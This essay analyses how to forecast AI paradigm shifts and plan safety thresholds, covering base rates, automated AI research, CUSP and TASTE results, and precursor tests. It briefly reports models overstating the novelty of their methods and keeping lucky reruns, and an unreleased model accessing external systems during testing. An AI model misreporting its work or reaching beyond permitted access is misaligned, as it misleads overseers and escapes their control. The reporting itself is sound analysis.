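One reply is to use several reference classes at once. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example of whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Davidson similarly hoped that several weak arguments together would narrow down the answer. This is better than quoting one number because it shows the uncertainty. But it still relies on intuition, because someone has to choose the classes and decide how much weight to give each.

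Another reply is that forecasters can earn trust through their record, but that would take a very long time for paradigm shifts. Suppose one forecaster expects one shift every 16 years and another expects three. The number of shifts by 2042 might still favour the wrong forecaster, since there is an 8% chance of three or more if the lower rate is correct and a 20% chance of one or none if the higher rate is correct.

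Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to using such forecasts in public policy. They think that governments must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and that a number based on intuition is not an adequate justification. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. By that standard, a developer could reasonably use a rough base rate to decide how early to start work on safeguards, but a government would need better evidence to restrict the release of open models.

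### Hindsight and moving cut-offs

Alexander's list of landmarks in the development of today's language models has no entries between 1967 and 2010. It omits LSTM, a recurrent network invented in 1997, because those models no longer use it. Yet LSTM was still the leading design twenty years after its invention. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), a study of how breakthroughs replace dominant ideas, identifies it as the invention that the transformer displaced.

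Alexander compares his list to an evolutionary tree. It traces one model's ancestors, so it leaves out the other branches. It can also leave out recent inventions whose importance is not yet clear. Both omissions make the rate look too low. But people remember recent advances better than old ones of the same size, which makes the recent rate look too high.

Lindy's law partly avoids this problem because it uses only the date of the latest shift, so leaving out LSTM doesn't change Alexander's nine years. But the estimate then depends entirely on which shift counts as the latest. If reasoning models were as big a shift as the transformer, the chance of another within three years rises from 25% to 60%.

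The gaps in Alexander's list shrink from 43 years to seven, then five, then two. Gaps can shrink like this even when progress is slowing, if the cut-off for inclusion is low. Suppose four inventions arrive after waits of 8, 6, 4 and 2 years and contribute 80, 42, 20 and 6 points of progress. The inventions arrive faster and faster, but progress falls from 10 points a year to 3. With a cut-off of 30 points, only the first two would be counted, and inventions would appear to stop after that.

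There is some reason to suspect this in AI. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth a 352-fold increase in computing power and reasoning models about a tenfold one, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. But other measurements suggest that the field has not been slowing down. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that efficiency gains did not clearly slow after the transformer and may have sped up slightly. Epoch AI's index also rose faster after reasoning models arrived. Growing computing budgets may still have hidden a shortage of new ideas.

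### More researchers, harder problems

The easiest discoveries may come first, so each new paradigm might take longer to find than the last. Alexander replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually quickly, and AI systems may soon add to their number. He therefore treats the estimate from Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm.

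Davidson's trials show when this reply works. Suppose every 1% increase in the total amount of research ever done has the same chance of producing a shift. If the total grows by 20% a year, there are about 18 such increases each year, so the rate of shifts stays constant even though each shift takes more work than the last. If the number of researchers stops growing, the total grows by a smaller percentage each year, so shifts become rarer. A constant base rate therefore assumes that research keeps growing, much as Merton's account of multiple discovery would suggest.

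Greenblatt also argues that as a field grows, its progress comes from more contributions, so a single one has less effect on the total. Trend-breaking advances should then become rarer even if researchers keep having good ideas. Greenblatt adds that this argument is weaker if a few contributions are far more important than the rest.

Suppose a field grows from 10 contributions a year to 1,000. If all contributions are equally important, each one's share of the year's progress falls from 10% to 0.1%. If instead the second most important is half as important as the first, the third is a third as important as the first, and so on, the top contribution's share falls only from 34% to 13%, so one idea can still noticeably change the trend.

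Alexander thinks extrapolating the current trend is a better guide than waiting for the next paradigm. In his view, new paradigms have been useful when an old one stopped turning computing power into results efficiently, and companies won't risk pursuing them while the old one still works. If progress stalled, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas they already had, and then progress would resume where it had stopped. This resembles Mensch's theory that firms turn to radical ideas only in a depression.

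If Alexander is right, a constant base rate will be too high while existing methods work and too low once they fail. But reasoning models fit his argument poorly, because at least one company developed them without waiting for existing methods to stall. OpenAI got them working in 2023, the same year it released GPT-4, when larger pretraining runs were still producing much better models.

### From idea to effect

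The *International AI Safety Report* also objects that even a fundamental breakthrough might not improve capabilities for many years, because developers may have to adapt it to existing chips, software and working habits.

Alexander answers that most of the transformer's delay came from scaling up, which companies have now done, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it a very large training run. The history of reasoning models supports him, since OpenAI released o1 within about a year of its early results and competitors followed within months. But reasoning training builds on ordinary transformers. A design that replaced the transformer might need new software and much longer testing before anyone risked an expensive run on it.

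A delay between an idea and its effect doesn't necessarily reduce the rate at which shifts take effect. If every shift took five years to improve capabilities, the effects of the next five years would come from ideas that people have had since 2021. A forecast that counted only ideas nobody has had yet would miss them. In late 2023, for example, it would have been a mistake to forecast when someone would invent the next paradigm, because OpenAI already had it. Planners would find it more useful to count shifts by the date of their first large effect.

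### What a usable count would need

A better base rate would require deciding what counts as a breakthrough before drawing up the list. The rule for inclusion would need to specify how large an invention's effect must be, how to measure that effect and which date to use. Ideally, one group would apply the rule and another would make the forecast, so that nobody could adjust the list to get a preferred answer.

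Measured effects can produce a very different list from memory. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much computing power each invention saved at 2023 budgets. Adding their figure for reasoning models gives the following counts since 2012:

| Smallest gain that counts | Inventions that qualify | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | The transformer | 19% |
| 5-fold | The transformer and reasoning models | 35% |
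| 3-fold | The transformer, reasoning models and a better balance between model size and data | 47% |

Neither Alexander's list nor Freethink's includes the better balance between model size and data, although Gundlach and colleagues found that it gave the second-largest gain. Both lists include training on human feedback, but the table does not. This training makes models more useful without making pretraining more efficient, as Gundlach and colleagues note of similar methods. Their study ends in 2023, so the table may also omit recent inventions other than reasoning models.

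The rule would also have to specify the scale of the test. In the smaller experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer had only about an eightfold advantage, so it would have failed a tenfold test that it now passes easily. Whoever keeps the count would need to remeasure promising inventions as training budgets grow.

*Innovation by Displacement* offers another possible measure, which is how much a paper displaces earlier work. Across ten cases, this identified breakthroughs better than the novelty of the paper's ideas did. The result fits the recent history of AI, in which important advances often combined existing techniques. But researchers need years of later citations to see what a paper has displaced, and the measure can't detect a method that a company keeps secret.

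For safety planning, it may be better to count jumps in capability, whatever methods produced them. A release might count if it puts the best score on a chosen index at least six months ahead of the earlier trend. The initial gain from reasoning models, about nine months, would count. So would Claude Mythos Preview's gain of about seven months on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, even though nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it involved a new idea. The index and the method of fitting the trend would have to stay the same, because changing either could create or remove a jump.

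State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast of this type. It predicts that some agent will fail half as often on new tasks after working for customers for a month, without its developer upgrading the model. This is roughly what continual learning would achieve. Because the forecast states an effect and a deadline, it is much easier to judge than Manifold's question about the next paradigm, though people could still disagree about which tasks count as new. An agent might also meet the forecast by keeping better notes, without changing its weights. That distinction would matter to someone counting training paradigms, but much less to a developer whose model had become more capable after its safety tests.

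## Does AI that does research change the rate, or make ideas predictable?

Base rates for AI breakthroughs come from a period when people had the ideas and ran the experiments. AI agents now do a growing share of that work at the leading companies. If the agents speed up the supply of ideas, the old rates are too low. And if a model can judge which ideas will work before anyone tries them, forecasters might predict more than how often breakthroughs happen. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026.

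### Can models forecast science?

A language model has a training cutoff, a date after which it has seen almost no text. Researchers can therefore ask it about discoveries that are already public but that it hasn't read about. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, did this with a test called CUSP. It covers 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Those in the natural sciences came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from lists of popular papers and benchmark records. Wu and colleagues removed names that would give the answers away and wrote 17,429 questions of four types:

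- **Yes or no.** Will someone achieve a stated result by a stated date? Some questions describe the real result, and others an altered version of it.
- **Multiple choice.** Which of four approaches will solve a stated problem?
- **Free response.** Propose a method that would solve the problem. Another language model marks the proposal out of 10.
- **Date.** In which month will the result become public?

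One advance, made public in December 2025, showed that certain compounds strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by then, chose the wrong approach from the four options, and gave November 2029 as the date.

The table gives results for advances that became public after each model's cutoff.

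| Model | Yes or no (guessing: 50%) | Multiple choice (guessing: 25%) | Free response (out of 10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4 months late |

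All six models were much better than chance at picking the approach, but none was clearly better than chance at predicting whether a result would come. This doesn't necessarily contradict Popper, whose argument implies that content should be the hardest thing to predict. Each multiple-choice question was written from the published paper, so the right idea was already among the options and the models only had to pick it out.

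The free-response task is a better test of predicting content. GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method that researchers had actually used, the best result of the six. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the score for similarity rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Similarity is a harsh standard, though, because a problem can have several good solutions.

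The forecast dates are late partly because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that half of a hundred open problems will take more than three years to solve. Only the problems that people solved early can enter the test, and on those the model's forecasts will look too late. This selection doesn't explain the yes-or-no results, because a model that was good at judging what works should have told real results from altered ones more often than chance.

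The models predicted dates more accurately in AI than in other sciences. On a scale where 1 means the exact month, they averaged 0.48 in AI, 0.27 in biology and 0.20 in chemistry. But they picked the correct approach less often in AI (53%) than in biology (64%).

People given the same evidence as GPT-4o did better. On 100 advances in AI, they got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with GPT-4o's 52.5%, and 67% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 40%. However, they answered after the events, and although they were told to skip anything they recognised, they could still have known which directions had succeeded. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and even GPT-5.4 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results can't show how people compare with the best models.

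### Judging proposals

Researchers also make a forecast when they choose a project, because they must guess which idea will pay off before they try it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could make such choices. Baig and colleagues collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and recorded which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher.

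With only 92 pairs, coin flips would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so this is weak evidence that even the best model had any such judgement. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two other models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). These low scores are surprising because the models are much stronger at most other things. But TASTE measures agreement with experienced people, who may be wrong about which experiment would have been more useful.

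### Asking for a new training method

Epoch AI ran a more direct test of invention to see whether a model could match a recent human invention that it had never read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test.

The invention refined the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Normally, a program that crashes gets the same zero reward as one that runs but gives the wrong answer, so the model learns little about what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a method, SDPO, that also uses the error message. The model processes its attempt again with the message included. The training algorithm then moves the model's original prediction for each token towards the one it makes with the message.

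Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access, and told them to invent something better. By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the luckiest result. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and the remaining gain seemed to come from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and Owen and Bye conclude that its method failed to improve performance. In their reports, both models overstated how new and useful their methods were.

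The SDPO paper was probably in newer models' training data, but they still didn't fully match its results. Claude Fable 5 didn't either, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the models also had trouble making the idea work after they had it. This is only one invention, and a much smaller one than the first reasoning models, but an AI that struggles to reproduce a refinement from its description seems unlikely to produce a paradigm shift unaided.

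Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found similar weaknesses. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

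The agents had proposed directions very close to those the human researchers had taken. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and gave up. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues thought the papers' quality was too poor for such bias to explain the rejections.

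These agents did well at thinking of the idea, which Popper's argument suggests should be the hardest part, but they failed to find out whether it was any good.

### Problems with a clear score

AI systems do much better when they can measure success quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten faults, including deception and flattery, to reduce in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

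For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one fault. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage, and Chen and colleagues put the agents' cost at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents' scores rose while the variety of their methods declined slightly, so they didn't need a wider range of ideas to improve.

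Mathematics has an even better way to check answers, and AI has now solved some of its most famous problems. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. According to Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), it used tools from algebraic number theory that no one had thought to apply. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was in Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

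These results make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. Jeannot still considers it unproven that AI can produce paradigm shifts. That objection may be fair for science in general, since mathematicians had already stated both problems and would recognise a solution. It is weaker for AI research, where higher test scores were already a recognised goal. The transformer and reasoning models also both combined existing parts, much as OpenAI's model combined an existing problem with existing tools.

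The greater obstacle is probably the cost of testing. An agent can try a method on a small model in half an hour, but some of the most important inventions show their full value only in large training runs. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The largest training runs use at least tens of millions of times as much chip time as a half-hour experiment on one chip, and no company can afford 150 of them.

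### Has AI research already sped up?

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

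The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the arrival of reasoning models. So if METR is right, the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled from a baseline that already included the speedup after o1.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Outsiders can't judge most of the case because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

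A doubled pace seems hard to reconcile with the rejected papers and the failure to match SDPO. One explanation is that AI can speed up research without supplying the main ideas. The Decoder reports that two leading contributors to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible told METR they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An agent that runs such experiments quickly would help a researcher reach the good ideas sooner. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was using stronger models than those outsiders tested.

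Some well-informed forecasters had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration was clear only in data that included unreleased models.

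### What a faster rate does to the forecast

The rate of progress on benchmarks is different from the rate of new ideas. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, connects the two in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as normal. If computing power normally contributes half as much as methods do, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast.

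Applying a doubled or tripled rate to the earlier lists of paradigm shifts gives these chances of another shift within three years:

| What counts as a shift | Old rate | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning only (one since 1967) | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| The transformer only (one since 2010) | 17% | 31% | 43% |
| The transformer and reasoning models (two since 2010) | 31% | 53% | 68% |
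| The transformer, training on human feedback and reasoning models (three since 2010) | 43% | 68% | 82% |

If the rate of paradigm shifts doubles or triples, the chance of at least one in a given period rises by less, because some of the extra shifts would come in periods that already had one. If only the transformer counts as a shift, tripling the rate gives a 43% chance, the same as the longest list gives at the old rate. The definition of a paradigm shift therefore matters as much as a threefold speed-up.

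The table assumes that the new rate starts at once and stays constant. If the rate changes during the three years, the forecaster can use its average. For example, if transformer-sized shifts came at the old rate in the first year, twice that rate in the second and four times that rate in the third, the chance would be 35%.

Whether the rate would keep rising depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson's model counts 1% increases in the total amount of research ever done, and 20% annual growth gives about 18 a year. Suppose AI suddenly multiplies research labour by ten, and labour then keeps growing by 20% a year. There would be about 110 increases in the first year, 59 in the second and 43 in the third, and the number would gradually fall back towards 18. The chance of a transformer-sized shift in those three years would be 52%. However, a single boost to labour would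 not raise the rate permanently. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, where AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

Research also needs more than labour. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, so ten times as much labour produces about 3.2 (√10) times as much progress in methods. But if half of a project's time goes on experiments that can't be shortened, making everything else ten times faster would cut the project only to 55% of its old length, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, according to Mowshowitz.

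The biggest uncertainty is whether large ideas will arrive faster along with small ones. METR measured total progress, which could double because agents find many more minor improvements, even if paradigm shifts stay as rare as before. If Alexander is right that companies turn to new paradigms only when old ones stop working, AI could delay the next shift by getting more out of current methods. A forecaster should therefore raise the base rate, but doesn't yet have good reason to multiply it by METR's full speed-up. For transformer-sized shifts, any probability between 17% (the old rate) and 43% (triple that rate) seems defensible.

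### Is a complete prediction an invention?

If a future model did well on CUSP's free-response task and described next year's best training method in full, it would already have produced the idea, as Popper's argument implies. But it might not be able to identify that idea as the right one.

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows the difference. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The experiment's software then locked the text so that the agent could not change it after seeing the result. Every winning method was therefore fully described before anyone knew it would win, as were many others that looked promising but did worse. The agents had to run the methods to find out which were better.

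A machine that fully describes a method has invented it in a sense a patent office might recognise, but it has predicted a breakthrough only if it can also forecast that the method will work. If it could do that reliably without experiments, the forecast would be an early discovery. Results from CUSP and TASTE suggest that models are much closer to writing plausible proposals than to making such forecasts.

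Testing that takes little effort could still help forecasters predict when some inventions will arrive. Automated research on narrow problems is beginning to resemble the thief's search through every setting of a lock, which has a known end. Agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on seven faults, so a forecaster could reasonably expect them to do the same on a similar eighth fault within a few days, even without knowing what the method would be. Forecasters have no such record for paradigm shifts, and no list of candidates to work through.

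A company's AI systems still couldn't reliably predict all of the company's own future results, because Popper's self-prediction proof applies to machines as much as to people. But they might predict what a rival will discover if the company has already discovered the same thing.

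## How can safety thresholds be planned around ideas nobody can date?

Safeguards against a dangerous ability take time to build. A developer may have to protect a model's weights from theft, train filters that catch misuse, and check that both work. The developer needs some warning to finish before a model crosses a capability threshold, but neither people nor AI systems can yet predict when the next paradigm shift will come. AI companies have therefore looked for warning signs in tests of their existing models.

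### Precursor tests and safety margins

Dangerous abilities usually build on easier ones. Before a model can break into a well-defended network on its own, for example, it should be able to find a single flaw and write code that exploits it. A precursor test measures one of these easier abilities, and as long as a model fails it, the developer assumes that the dangerous ability is still some way off. The distance between passing the precursor test and having the dangerous ability is the safety margin, or safety buffer.

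The developer also has to repeat the tests before a model could cross the whole margin. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra computing power. It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin, wider than the fourfold interval, so that no model would cross it between tests. By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided testing into a quick preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one for models notably more capable than the last one tested.

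All these tools assume that progress is smooth in some way.

| Tool | Assumption | How a new paradigm could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor test | Easier abilities appear first | Easy and dangerous abilities improve together |
| Safety margin | No single step is larger than the margin | One step crosses the whole margin |
| Re-testing every few months | The pace stays roughly the same | A model crosses the margin between two tests |
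| Re-testing after a set increase in computing power | The same increase brings a similar gain in ability | The same increase brings a much larger gain |

Measuring effective compute is meant to solve the last problem, but the developer has to know how much a new method improves a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A gain that large in one step would have exceeded a sixfold margin. OpenAI could still have tested its model partway through training, so it might have had a warning even though outsiders had none.

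### How the warning can fail

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no amount of extra testing can make such warnings reliable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI. They start from the fact that a test can prove a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

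Predicting a future model's abilities also requires assuming that measurable precursors exist and that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart think both assumptions are poorly supported. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it before the next test. Some third factor, even just a better way of drawing out a model's existing abilities, could improve both at once. They add that a fundamental breakthrough could bypass the expected sequence.

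A model's reliability could be such a third factor. Suppose the precursor is a 5-step attack and the danger is a 20-step attack, and a model passes either test if it succeeds half the time. It needs to get each step right 87% of the time to pass the first test and 97% to pass the second. If reliability rises gradually, the developer gets a warning when it reaches 87%. If a new training method raises it from 80% to 97% all at once, the model goes from failing both tests to passing both.

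This shows that a warning isn't guaranteed, but one may still be likely. After o1-preview, METR's time horizon took seven months to reach 90 minutes, so someone worried about models that could do 90-minute tasks would have had time to notice the increase.

Barnett and Thiergart also distinguish the danger that people will misuse a model from the danger that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes. In the first case, the developer can still discover an unexpected ability after training and decide not to release the model. In the second, this is no help, because the harm could begin during training or while staff are using the model.

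### How long does a margin last?

On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. If a dangerous ability appears 4 points above the score at which models pass the precursor test, it would follow the pass by six months at the earlier rate and by just over three months at the later one.

The developer may not get all of that time. If it tests every three months, a model could reach the precursor level the day after a test, and nobody would know until the next one. The developer would then have three months left at the slower pace and less than a week at the faster one. A jump of 4.7 points, like the initial one from reasoning models, would cross the whole margin immediately.

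A developer can calculate the margin it needs:

margin = pace × (time between tests + time to install safeguards) + largest sudden jump

A developer that tests every three months and takes six months to install safeguards needs a margin of 6 points if progress is 8 points a year with no jumps, and about 16 points if progress is 15 points a year with a jump of 4.7. With the wider margin, if progress stays at 8 points a year and the jump never comes, the developer would have to act about two years before the danger arrived, and would be under pressure to explain the warning away. A jump in a single ability, such as hacking, could also be much larger than one in the index.

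### Safeguards tied to tests

Companies can avoid forecasting dates by basing safeguards on what a model does in tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous area must have adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This second requirement partly addresses Barnett and Thiergart's concern about harm before release.

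The rule applies to any training method, but it may give very little warning. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra for a few days and concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than two weeks later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework.

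Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. But some models came close to a threshold, and tests couldn't show whether they had crossed it. AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* reports that Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer makes the original promise unconditionally. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Anthropic can use a report to consider a new training method that nobody had in mind when it set the thresholds, but this approach leaves more to the company's judgement.

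The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues recommend using several layers of safeguards, so that one failure doesn't lead directly to harm, and preparing society to withstand the harm that does occur. Neither measure requires knowing when the next breakthrough will come.

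### Planning by scenario

The research organisation RAND reviewed forecasts of AGI in April 2026. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues write that extending a trend cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, but they don't conclude that forecasting is worthless. They recommend using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. (Language models wrote most of the review's text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.)

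Suppose the best model is 12 points below a threshold and the safeguards will take nine months to build. A planner could compare four scenarios:

| Scenario | Time until the threshold | Safeguards started today would be |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows to 4 points a year | 36 months | 27 months early |
| Progress continues at 8 points a year | 18 months | 9 months early |
| Progress speeds up to 15 points a year | Just under 10 months | Less than a month early |
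| A new paradigm adds 4.7 points now and raises the pace from 8 to 15 | 6 months | 3 months late |

The last row shows that the planner also needs a quicker measure than the full safeguards, such as limiting a new model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It also shows the value of starting today, even though the trend would allow a nine-month delay.

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful in every scenario from those that make sense only in some. Governments will need experts who can test AI systems whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different paradigm. Strict safety rules for the near term make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon, so whoever adopts them should state that assumption and set conditions for reconsidering the rules.

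One condition they suggest for abandoning slow scenarios is that AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. Models have already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. A milestone that leads to a review is easier to specify in advance than one that sets off a fixed response, but a company under commercial pressure can ignore a review more easily than a firm promise to stop.

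### Widening the forecast

Planners can write scenarios without probabilities, but they will want probabilities when they have to choose between scenarios. In the example, if a paradigm shift like the last one came at any time in the next 12 months, the threshold would be reached within those 12 months. Counting one to three shifts since 2010 gives a 6% to 17% chance of this. The forecast then becomes "probably about 18 months, with a 6% to 17% chance of less than a year". If AI research assistants have doubled the rate of new paradigms, the chance is 12% to 31%.

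This is more useful than adding a few months to both ends of the forecast, because a paradigm shift raises the chance of early arrival but not of late arrival. The planner would need separate reasons to expect a slowdown, such as the rising cost of reinforcement learning that Ord described.

### Early signs of a new paradigm

Planners can also watch for signs of an invention before it has its full effect. Published papers are the earliest sign, but a weak one. STaR appeared in 2022 and contained much of the idea behind reasoning models, but many other papers looked equally promising. If 50 such papers appear each year and a paradigm shift comes every eight years, at most one paper in 400 will lead to a shift.

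A working prototype is much stronger evidence, but outsiders heard only rumours of OpenAI's prototype before the company released o1. One remedy is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes making this compulsory and says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators with this access at OpenAI in 2023 could have asked for new safety tests as soon as the method worked, although small experiments can understate what a method will do at scale.

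When other developers quickly copy a new method, it is too late for planners to prepare for the first company's model, but the copies confirm that the method works elsewhere and show what rivals will soon have. DeepSeek published R1's weights four months after o1-preview came out. A developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, so planners had at most four months to prepare for an open reasoning model.

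Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant sign of rapid gains to come. AI companies can measure it best, but may be reluctant to share the results with competitors and regulators. Sarma and colleagues want several signs tracked continuously, because yearly assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

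Another approach is to slow AI progress so that any warning leaves more time to respond. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for doing this. One reason it gives is that nobody knows exactly how much automated research will accelerate progress, so society may need a way to gain time.

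In November, Amodei proposed requiring a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Separately, it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

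The waiting period begins when a company has trained a better model, so nobody has to predict when that will happen or what method will produce it. But someone has to decide what counts as "significantly greater". Research also continues during the wait, because people can still use the previous model, which may be only slightly worse, and they could discover the next paradigm with it.

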